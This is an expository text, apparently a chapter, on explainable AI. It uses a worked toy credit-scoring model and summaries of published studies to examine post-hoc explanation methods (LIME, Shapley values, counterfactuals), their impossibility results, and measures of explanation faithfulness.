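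A rival lender might use an unreadable network and tell applicants nothing, but keep a time-stamped log of every input and decision. It would rate 0 for users and about 2 for investigators. An investigator could find the wrongly ticked box at this lender but not at the first, so which lender is more transparent depends on whether a user or an investigator is asking.

These ratings record whether a manual or a log exists. Only a test with readers can show whether the manual teaches them anything.

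### Four ways to show people the same model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such tests with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people in the United States estimated the prices of Manhattan flats. Four groups of about 250 had help from a model, and a fifth had none. The four groups saw the same flats, the same eight facts about each flat and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and people saw either the number by which it multiplied each feature or only the resulting price.

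For each flat, people with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two flats were traps. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it set far too high a price on an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms squeezed into 726 square feet. The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages:

| Model as shown | Error in predicting the model | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Own estimate for the overpriced flat |
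| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $1.48 million |
| Visible, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $1.38 million |
| Hidden, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $1.36 million |
| Hidden, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $1.25 million |

People predicted the visible two-feature model's answers most accurately, as the researchers had expected. But their predictions were still off by $132,000 on average, so seeing the whole of a very simple rule left them well short of fully understanding it.

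On ordinary flats, people would have done better to copy the model's prices than to adjust them. But those who saw the simple, visible version followed it no more closely than those who saw the hidden eight-feature version. The four groups that saw a model were about equally accurate, and much more accurate than the group without one.

Lower figures are better in the last column because the model's price was much too high. People who could see inside the model followed its mistaken price more closely. This happened again in a second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. In a third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, except among those who saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect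 that all the numbers on the screen distracted people from the flat itself.

Visibility did help the researchers find the flaw. The large weight on bathrooms showed them what sort of flat the model would misprice. Unlike the participants, who were trying to price flats, they were looking for a weakness. All the participants were laypeople and every model was a simple sum, so professionals using other models might behave differently.

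### Scoring explanations by prediction

The first column of that table shows simulatability, or how well someone given an explanation can predict what a model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, people see a case with an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case, the output and the explanation, and then predict the output for an altered case. An explanation fails the counterfactual test if it leads an applicant to predict approval without the late payments when the model would still refuse.

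Accuracy alone can mislead, because people often guess correctly without any explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore compares it with a baseline, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) puts the comparison in a formula:

simulatability = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Someone who knows nothing about the lender and always guesses "approve" is right about five of the eight kinds of applicant. If they learn that the lender refuses people with short histories, they get seven right, a gain of 25 percentage points. If they learn that it refuses such people only when they also have high debts or late payments, they get all eight right, a gain of 37.5 points. A loan officer who had already worked out the rule from experience would gain nothing from either explanation, so even this single measure gives different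 results for different readers.

Tests with people are hard to run on a large scale, so some researchers use a language model as the reader. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built such a benchmark with three programs that play a survival game, one that seeks diamonds, one that hoards items and one that avoids attacking monsters. In each of 41 scenarios, an explainer answers a question about a program's behaviour. A language model turns the answer into five predictions of what the program would do if the situation were different, and the benchmark runs the program to check them. The score is the share of correct predictions.

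The best existing method scored 0.20 for prediction. The researchers' method, which tests the doubtful claims in a draft explanation against the program before anyone reads it, scored 0.46. Fluency did not indicate how well a method scored. Language models that skipped such tests scored between 0.14 and 0.18 for prediction and at least 0.96 for fluency, while the method that scored 0.20 was a dashboard with a fluency of 0.26.

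Kim and colleagues also used three well-known datasets, on diabetes, reoffending and German credit applicants. A language model that could not examine the system it was explaining got the highest score on these datasets, 0.74, where chance would give 0.5. It seems to have guessed what any sensible model would do. When the researchers retrained the reoffending model without the number of previous crimes, the language model's score on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54. A high score for an explanation of a credit model may therefore reflect common knowledge about credit. No people took part in the benchmark, so it is still unknown whether an explanation that scores 0.46 helps a human reader more than one that scores 0.20.

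### Do explanations improve decisions?

A doctor or loan officer usually wants to make good decisions, and predicting what the model will do is at most a means to that. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies of how people decide with explainable AI (XAI), leaving out studies that only asked people to predict a model. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09. If results follow a bell curve, the second figure means that the average person with an explanation would beat about 54% of the people with advice alone. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain over advice alone was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. In one of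 the datasets that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed, expert dermatologists also did no better with explanations than with plain advice.

An average of this kind may hide real differences between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that explanations reliably helped people to spot deceptive texts. They did little for people judging whether a text was favourable, because they added hardly any useful information to what those people already had. Explanations can also have benefits that accuracy scores miss. In the experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts who had seen an explanation of an AI's general logic judged their own ability better, and then delegated tasks to the AI more often and more effectively.

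The same explanation can also affect different readers differently. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various imaginary image classifiers. Each explanation highlighted part of an image and came with a score for its own faithfulness. The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays. The students became the experts on the sex of monarch butterflies, because the researchers taught only them what to look for. In both cases the experts relied mostly on whether the highlighted part was the right place to look. The others tended to rely on the faithfulness score, though this result was statistically weaker. It is sensible for a doctor to reject a classifier that really does rely on the wrong part of an X-ray. But it is worrying if a doctor recommends one because the highlight fits medical knowledge,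 when a low score indicates that the highlight has little to do with what the classifier did.

### A set of scales

Nearly all of this is compatible with the view that transparency is a matter of degree. There is one scale for how well people can predict a model's behavior, another for how well they can catch its mistakes, and others for each of IEEE's five groups. On each scale, one system can be more transparent than another.

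That is correct, but it means giving up an overall score. In the Manhattan experiment, the visible two-feature model ranked first of the four for prediction and last for catching the mistake. To combine these results, someone would have to decide how far better prediction makes up for a worse estimate of an unusual flat, and a trainee who has to apply the rule by hand would decide differently from an inspector. A regulator could fix the weights, as the makers of university rankings do, but much of the resulting score would reflect the regulator's priorities.

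The trade-off in that experiment came partly from the screen, since a one-line warning almost removed it. A single scale would look more reasonable if every conflict were that easy to fix, but no warning will stop a toy's explanations from revealing things about its owner. The results so far favour the view that there are several kinds of transparency, each with its own degrees. Some overall comparisons are still possible, because a system that does at least as well as another on every scale, and better on one, is more transparent however the scales are weighted. For example, the lender would become more transparent if it kept its published rule and also started to log what its clerks type in, whatever people wanted the information for.

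## What post-hoc explanations can and cannot show

The eight-row table shows everything the credit model does, so nobody needs a post-hoc explanation of it. But the table also lets us test the methods people use on models they cannot read, because we can check each answer against it. We again use the applicant with a high debt ratio, recent late payments and a short credit history, whom the lender refuses at 0.80.

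### Fitting a straight line to the model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of the features. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weights in the sum are a feature attribution, which is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Formally, the explanation is the simple formula g that minimises

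L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, π weights each copy by its closeness to the original, L is the weighted sum of squared differences between f and g, and Ω penalizes complexity in g.

The credit model has so few features that we can use all eight kinds of applicant instead of a sample. Write 1 for a feature that an applicant has and 0 for one that they lack. If all eight kinds count equally, the best fit is

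score ≈ 0.15 + 0.25 × high debt + 0.25 × late payments + 0.25 × short history

Each 0.25 is the difference between two averages. The four kinds of applicant with a short history score 0.20, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80, for an average of 0.65. The four with a longer history score 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, for an average of 0.40. High debt and late payments give the same two averages, so the explanation rates all three factors equally.

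The formula fits only roughly, because a sum cannot reproduce the "or" in the lender's rule. It gives our applicant 0.90 instead of 0.80. It also gives 0.65 to someone with high debts, late payments and a long history, whom the lender approves at 0.50. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly non-linear around the case, and they suggest telling users how well the formula fits. Here it accounts for 73% of the variation in the scores.

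Equal weights are a simplification, because LIME gives closer copies more weight. Suppose a copy's weight halves with each feature that differs from the applicant's. The attributions are then 0.18 for debt, 0.18 for late payments and 0.28 for the short history. If the weight instead falls to a tenth with each difference, they are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30. The model is the same throughout, but the attributions change because the second weighting defines "local" more narrowly.

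### Sharing out the score

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular SHAP method on them. The calculation needs a reference profile, which is the comparison case against which a feature's effect is calculated. Suppose this is an applicant with none of the three problems, who scores 0.10. We switch the features one at a time from the reference profile to the actual applicant, and note how far each switch moves the score. The result depends on the order, so we go through all six orders and take the average:

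| Order of switching | High debt | Late payments | Short history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| debt, late payments, history | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| debt, history, late payments | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| late payments, debt, history | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| late payments, history, debt | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| history, debt, late payments | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| history, late payments, debt | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.233** | **0.233** | **0.233** |

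The three values add up to 0.70, the gap between 0.10 and 0.80. They also divide the last 0.20 in the lender's rule, which applies only when a short history occurs with another problem. In each order, the whole 0.20 goes to the switch that completes the combination, which is the short history in four orders and debt or late payments in the other two. This is a reasonable convention for dividing the 0.20, but nobody could have discovered the split by studying the model.

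With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score after switching only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee defend this formula with a uniqueness theorem. Once we have decided how to treat the features that are not yet switched, no other additive attribution has all of these properties:

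- The attributions account exactly for the model's output.
- A feature that is missing from the case gets 0.
- If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination, its attribution does not fall.

They also showed that a linear fit with suitable weights gives exactly the Shapley values. For the credit model, this amounts to forcing the equal-weights line above through two points, the reference profile's 0.10 and the applicant's 0.80, so each feature gets 0.233 instead of 0.25. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that this requirement has a practical benefit, because two applicants with identical SHAP explanations must have received the same decision, whereas two with identical LIME explanations may not have.

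### The same refusal with another comparison

Now take as the reference profile someone who has late payments and no other problem. The lender approves this person at 0.50. Both people have late payments, so there is nothing to switch and that feature gets 0. Adding high debt to late payments never changes the score, so debt gets 0 as well. The short history gets the whole gap of 0.30. With a third reference profile, someone whose only problem is a short history, the result is the reverse:

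| Reference profile | Its score | High debt | Late payments | Short history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No problems | 0.10 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Late payments only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Short history only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The lender would approve all three of these people, and the model is the same in every row. But the short history accounts for a third of the gap, all of it or none of it, depending on the row.

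The answer depends on the comparison in the question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures (2020)* draws on research which found that when people explain things to each other, they answer questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, likewise interpret Shapley values as contrasts between a case and a chosen set of reference cases. If the applicant asks why a neighbour with late payments got a loan when they did not, the answer is the neighbour's longer history. If they ask about a colleague with an equally short history, the answer is the applicant's debts and late payments.

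SHAP usually compares a case with the average over many people instead of a single reference profile. If half of those people have no problems and half have only late payments, debt and late payments get 0.117 each and the short history gets 0.267. So if a lender uses its current customers as the reference, the same applicant could get different SHAP values next year even if the model has not changed.

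### The smallest change that would have helped

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such statements about automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. In symbols, the counterfactual for a case x is

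x′ = the case closest to x for which decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

This requires a measure of distance. The simplest one for the credit model is the number of features that change. Removing the features one at a time showed that a longer credit history is the only single change that gets this applicant the loan, so the explanation is "you would have got the loan if your credit history had been longer". This is true, but the applicant can do little about it except wait. Clearing both the debts and the late payments would bring the score to 0.20, and some people could do that in months, but it counts as a larger change because it involves two features. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person is able to change.

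Real programs may not find the smallest change. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) points out that practical methods only search for some nearby case with a different decision. Such a search might return an applicant with none of the three problems. The lender would approve that person, but our applicant might conclude that they had to fix all three.

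### What a comparison establishes

A counterfactual shows, for one stated comparison, that a decision depends on a feature and in which direction. Anyone who can run the model can check this in two runs. A Shapley value covers many comparisons and is harder to interpret. If it is not zero, switching the feature changes the score in at least one combination of the other features. A positive value means that the increases outweigh any decreases. A value of zero may mean that the feature has no effect, or that its effects cancel out.

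Even such limited knowledge can be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of new messages from the same collection. For one message, LIME showed that the program was relying on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who sees this has enough reason to distrust the program without knowing anything else about how it works.

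An applicant usually also wants to know what would change the decision. A second lender might start at 0.10, add 0.233 for each of the three features and, like the first, refuse anyone above 0.60. It would give our applicant the same score of 0.80 and, with the no-problems reference profile, the same Shapley values of 0.233 for each feature. Clearing the debts alone would lower the score to about 0.57 and get the applicant the loan at this lender, but would achieve nothing at the original one. Because the two explanations are identical, the applicant cannot tell from them whether paying off the debts would help.

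### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem is about what happens near a particular case when one feature changes by up to some amount δ. A user might ask, for example, whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. The theorem has four conditions:

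- The attribution method is complete, which means that the attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the reference cases.
- The method is linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values that extends more than δ in both directions, and some of the reference cases lie in the part of that range beyond δ.
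- The user knows only that the model belongs to a rich class. For each behaviour near the case that the user wants to tell apart, the class must contain every model that behaves that way nearby and consists of two joined linear pieces elsewhere.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the first two conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the model's output along a path from a reference case to the actual one. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy the last condition.

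Now consider any test that uses only the attributions to decide between two behaviours, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". Let the specificity be the probability that the test correctly reports "rises", for whichever rising model it handles worst, and let the sensitivity be the same for "falls". The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. So no such test can guarantee a better result than guessing.

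The proof shows that a model can combine any behaviour near the case with any attribution. Suppose two models use only income, and both give someone on £30,000 a risk score of 0.70. If both also average 0.50 over the reference cases, completeness forces the attribution to be 0.20 for both. But one model's score may fall as income rises from £30,000 while the other's rises, provided their scores at more distant incomes keep the averages equal. The attribution depends on those distant cases, so it doesn't show how the score changes near £30,000.

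The theorem is about what users can infer from methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP. Later papers sometimes misdescribe it as showing that no method can be both.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP might still work well on typical models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. They tested whether explanations could be used to tell if raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes at the case itself, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. These results suggest that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in ordinary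 models.

The theorem has several exceptions. Most attribution methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer, although SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not. The theorem also does not cover features with only two values, like those in the credit model, though the example of the two lenders above shows that the same problem can occur with them.

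The most useful way around the limits of post-hoc explanations is to test the model directly. To find out what a higher income would do, for example, someone can change the income and run the model again. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of relevant sensitivities with no false alarms. A lender can easily do that many runs, but an applicant without access to the model cannot use this method.

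Günther and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They consider all the models that a person thinks possible and that give the known output for the case. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. They proved that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's overall average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with that case. A deep enough tree can satisfy these constraints and still give almost any output for cases that share none.

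If the tree's depth has a known limit, SHAP becomes informative. Günther and colleagues conclude that developers should provide more than an explanation of a single case. They could vouch for the simplicity of the model, or for the explanation's stability across a region of similar cases. Real models are probably simpler than the deepest possible tree, so SHAP values may often be a better guide than the proof suggests. But a reader cannot tell from the SHAP values how simple the model is.

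### Redundant and correlated features

In the credit model, high debt and late payments are redundant, since either is enough to add the 0.40 and, with a short history, the further 0.20. An applicant with high debt and a short history but no late payments scores 0.80, and with the no-problems reference profile the Shapley values are 0.50 for debt and 0.20 for history. If the applicant then misses a payment, the score stays at 0.80, but debt's Shapley value falls to 0.233. Debt seems to have become less important, but only because late payments are now a second route to the same score, so paying off the debt alone would no longer change it. The counterfactual method handles redundancy worse in one respect, because changing only debt or only late payments has no effect, so neither appears in the explanation.

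Features can also be redundant because they are correlated in the data. Income and debt ratio, for example, may carry much of the same information, so a model can rely on either one. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stay stable when engineers retrain it, and rank every pair. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce equally good models, one of which relies more on income and the other on debt ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and debt ratio first for the other, so it isn't stable, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models unless it leaves the two features tied.

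Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties where the order keeps changing. This helps a researcher who wants to know which features matter for predicting default. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because a single model made the decision and may have relied heavily on one of the tied features.

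### Test cases that could not exist

All these methods run the model on invented cases, some of which may be absurd. If a model uses both age and length of credit history, changing one without the other can produce a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The training data contain nobody like that, so the model's output for such a person is more or less arbitrary, but it still affects the explanation.

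In *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, Lahiri and Edakunni (2020) point out that LIME draws its altered copies as if the features were independent. They trained a neural network to generate more realistic copies and fitted separate linear formulas to different regions. In a test on loans from the American company LendingClub, they explained one case and then changed only the feature that measures the use of available credit. Once this feature passed 81.4, different features ranked as most important. An explanation that is right about one applicant can therefore be wrong about another who is nearly the same.

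Another remedy is to use the known features to guess the missing ones, which is how Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP. Then v(S) is the average output for real people who share the known values, instead of the output for an invented case. This average is hard to estimate, so the usual software still treats the features as independent.

The remedy also has a drawback, because it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.40 for late payments and ignores reminder letters, although the file lists both. Half the customers have late payments and letters, and the other half have neither. For a customer with both, the independent version of SHAP gives 0.20 to late payments and 0 to letters, but it relies on nonexistent customers who have one without the other. The version that respects the data gives 0.10 to each, because knowing that a customer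 has letters is enough to know that they have late payments.

Which version is better depends on the question. To find out whether the model uses reminder letters, an auditor needs the independent version, even though it includes absurd cases. But Günther and colleagues show that when real cases occupy only a small part of the possible range, someone can change this version's SHAP values by changing the model's outputs for impossible cases, without changing its output for any real person.

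### When methods disagree

An explanation can look sensible and still have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that produce heatmaps for image networks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever it has learned, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Heatmaps from plain gradients changed, as they should, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned.

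Krishna and colleagues (2022) studied conflicts between explanation methods, which they called the disagreement problem. They applied methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients to the same trained models and got substantially different attributions. According to *XALIGN* (2026), the data scientists Krishna's team interviewed often encountered such conflicts at work but had no efficient way to understand them.

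Later work has done more to explain the disagreement than to remove it. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace it to choices built into each method that users rarely see, such as the reference profile and what it means for a feature to be absent. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, and they want researchers to report these choices with their results. *GRANITE* (2026) divides the causes into how a method fills in absent features and how it handles interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another. It shows that statistical dependence between features can cause disagreement even when the model has no interactions. It also looks for regions of the data where explanations agree.

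Explanations can also differ even when they all come from the same method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models whose predictions agreed, and the explanations still differed. The paper attributes the difference to the type of model. A lender that replaced its decision trees with a neural network might therefore make the same decisions but give different reasons for them.

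Sarpong and Commey's argument fits the credit model well. The Shapley values and the counterfactual differ on the importance of debt because they answer different questions, and neither is a more complete version of the other. Results like these favour the view that there are several kinds of transparency. But in some disagreements, one explanation is wrong. A heatmap that barely changes when the network's weights are randomized is poor evidence of what the network learned. Telling the two situations apart requires stating what each explanation is meant to show and then testing it with faithfulness measures. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that ambiguity can let providers select explanations that are hard to contest.

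### Mechanisms, motives and justifications

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals require only running a model, not looking inside it. This makes them widely applicable, but they cannot distinguish between programs that always give the same outputs. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the formal properties that an attribution method may have. It is attractive when an engineer only tidies up some code, since the reasons given for a refusal should not change. But the two decision trees for the credit model also give the same outputs, so running them cannot reveal which one the lender uses. Finding out requires reading the program or, if it is a neural network, studying its internal states.

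The methods also do not show why the lender has this rule. The lender may penalise short histories because borrowers with short histories defaulted more often in the past, or because a director distrusts new customers. The eight rows of the table are the same in both cases, and so are all the explanations calculated from them.

Post-hoc explanations cannot show that a lender was justified in refusing a loan. A recent immigrant can learn from a counterfactual that the lender counts a short credit history against applicants. To challenge that rule as unfair to newcomers, they need evidence about how newcomers repay their loans and an argument about how lenders ought to treat them.

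## Measuring how faithful an explanation is

When two explanations of the same refusal conflict, they may answer different questions, or one of them may be wrong about the model. Someone who can run the model can investigate by changing some of the applicant's details, running it again and checking whether the score moves as the explanation implies. Shanklin and colleagues studied eight published measures that work roughly like this, and sorted them into three families according to what they require:

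- Attributions should predict how much the score changes.
- The score should move when someone removes the features that the explanation names.
- The score should stay high when someone keeps only those features.

Seven runs of the credit model give almost all the numbers these measures need for the applicant with a high debt ratio, late payments and a short history. Removing a feature here means switching it to its value in the problem-free reference profile.

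| Features removed | Score left | Fall from 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High debt | 0.80 | 0 |
| Late payments | 0.80 | 0 |
| Short history | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| High debt, late payments | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| High debt, short history | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Late payments, short history | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.70 |

### Removing the named features or keeping only them

Some explanations only name features, without giving them numbers. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, introduced two measures for such explanations:

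comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

loss under sufficiency(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Here x is the case, s is the score and R is the set of features that the explanation names. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score depended on those features. A low loss is also good because it means those features are enough to produce the score.

| Explanation names | Comprehensiveness | Loss under sufficiency |
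| --- | --- | --- |
| Short history | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| High debt | 0 | 0.30 |
| High debt, late payments | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| High debt, short history | 0.30 | 0 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0 |

If the lender may give only one reason, the two measures rank "short history" and "high debt" in opposite order. Comprehensiveness favours "short history", by 0.30 to 0. Sufficiency favours "high debt", because keeping only the debt loses 0.30 and keeping only the short history loses 0.60. Both results are correct, because the lender would have approved this applicant with a longer history, but would also have approved someone whose only problem was a short history.

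The measures also rank pairs of reasons differently. Comprehensiveness ranks "high debt and late payments" first, though this pair leaves out short history, the only feature whose removal would have got the applicant the loan. Sufficiency ranks "high debt and short history" first, because this pair reproduces the whole 0.80. Naming all three features gives the best result on both measures, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of the same length.

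The conflict comes from how the credit model combines its features. Keeping only the short history is the same as removing the debt and the late payments, so the loss for one set of features equals the comprehensiveness of all the others. If a model adds up its features, as the SCHUFA score does, comprehensiveness and loss add up to the same total for every explanation. The two measures then agree, because the explanation with the highest comprehensiveness also has the lowest loss.

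Averaging over several explanation lengths can still rate very different rankings as equally faithful. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes features one after another, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and averages the drops in the model's output. If the explanation ranks the short history first, the drops are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.70. If it ranks debt first, late payments second and history last, they are 0, 0.60 and 0.70. Both sets add up to 1.30, so the two rankings have the same AOPC.

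### Predicting how the score changes

A feature attribution gives numbers, so we can check how well they predict the falls. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure called infidelity:

infidelity(φ) = average over I of ( I·φ − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

φ is the list of attributions and I is a change to the case. In the credit model, I has a 1 for each feature we remove and a 0 for each we keep, so I·φ is the sum of the removed features' attributions. The square brackets contain the actual fall in the score. Lower infidelity is better.

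We can use this to compare the Shapley values, which are 0.233 for each feature, with the leave-one-out attribution, which gives each feature the fall from removing it alone. That is 0 for debt, 0 for late payments and 0.30 for the short history. If we remove debt and late payments together, the Shapley values predict a fall of 0.467 and leave-one-out predicts no fall at all. The actual fall is 0.60, so the squared errors are 0.018 and 0.36. These are the averages:

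| Attribution (debt, late payments, history) | Infidelity over all seven removals | Infidelity over the three single removals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley: 0.233, 0.233, 0.233 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| Leave-one-out: 0, 0, 0.30 | 0.074 | 0 |
| Equal shares: 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

The Shapley values are more faithful than leave-one-out over all seven removals, but less faithful over the single removals, where leave-one-out is perfect. The two columns use the same model, applicant and formula, and differ only in the choice of test cases. A guess of 0.20 for each feature, shown in the last row, is more faithful than the Shapley values in both columns.

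Yeh and colleagues proved that the best attribution depends on the choice of test changes, and that several well-known methods are each best for some choice. Leave-one-out is best when the tests remove one feature at a time, and Shapley values are best when the tests follow a particular weighting that favours very small and very large sets of features. As the changes become tiny, the best attribution approaches the gradient. A new method's record-low infidelity may therefore reflect the choice of test changes more than the method itself.

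Another measure, the faithfulness correlation in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), uses sets of features of one fixed size. For each set, it adds up the attributions and records how far the model's score falls when those features are removed. The result is the correlation between the sums and the falls, from −1 (worst) to 1 (perfect). Leave-one-out gets 1 with sets of one feature but −1 with sets of two, because the only pair with a sum of 0 has the largest fall. The correlation is undefined for the Shapley values at both sizes, because their sums are all equal. Real models have too many sets to try them all, so researchers use a random sample, which adds some error.

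Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict with one another. They built a model with four features and compared three attributions for the same output. Each attribution scored best on a different measure. In their model, as in the credit model, adding a feature never lowers the score, so these conflicts can arise even in a model that behaves normally.

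### Faithfulness as one incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues write all eight measures in a common form:

faithfulness(e) = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, and the other symbols stand for three choices. The comparisons, ν, are the altered cases ω on which to run the model. The assessment, ℓ, defines a good result on each case. The aggregation, A, combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the case without the named features, and its assessment is the fall in the score. The two infidelity columns above use the same assessment and aggregation but different comparisons.

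The framework helps explain why measures of faithfulness disagree. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single requirement that an explanation be accurate about the model. This requirement doesn't specify what the explanation claims, so anyone who measures faithfulness has to specify it, and people do so differently. Alternatively, researchers may have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people do of fairness, or the measures may be noisy readings of one quantity.

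The credit model is evidence against the noisy-readings view, because all its numbers are exact and the measures still conflict. When the lender gives "short history" as its reason, it could mean that the refusal depended on the short history or that a short history was enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, which is true, and sufficiency tests the second, which is false.

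Shanklin and colleagues make a weaker case against rival concepts. Their framework admits only measures that depend on the model solely through its scores for the case and for the comparisons. This excludes the view that a faithful explanation must match the model's internal steps, so the remaining measures unsurprisingly share a standard of accuracy. For example, no measure in the framework can distinguish the two decision trees for the credit model, because they reach the same decisions by different paths. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival concept based on internal computation, and call the understanding shared by their eight measures behavioural. Their argument seems right for behavioural measures, but it does not show that everyone who asks for faithful explanations wants the same thing.

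The framework also covers only two forms of explanation, feature attributions and lists of named features. Shanklin and colleagues think a similar analysis may extend to counterfactual explanations. An earlier framework by Dasgupta and colleagues offers a way to test that idea, because it covers counterfactuals as well as rules and explanations that point to similar cases. It defines sufficiency as the probability that another case to which the explanation applies gets the same decision. This measure fits the common form well. The comparisons are other applicants, the assessment is whether they get the same decision, and the aggregation is the average.

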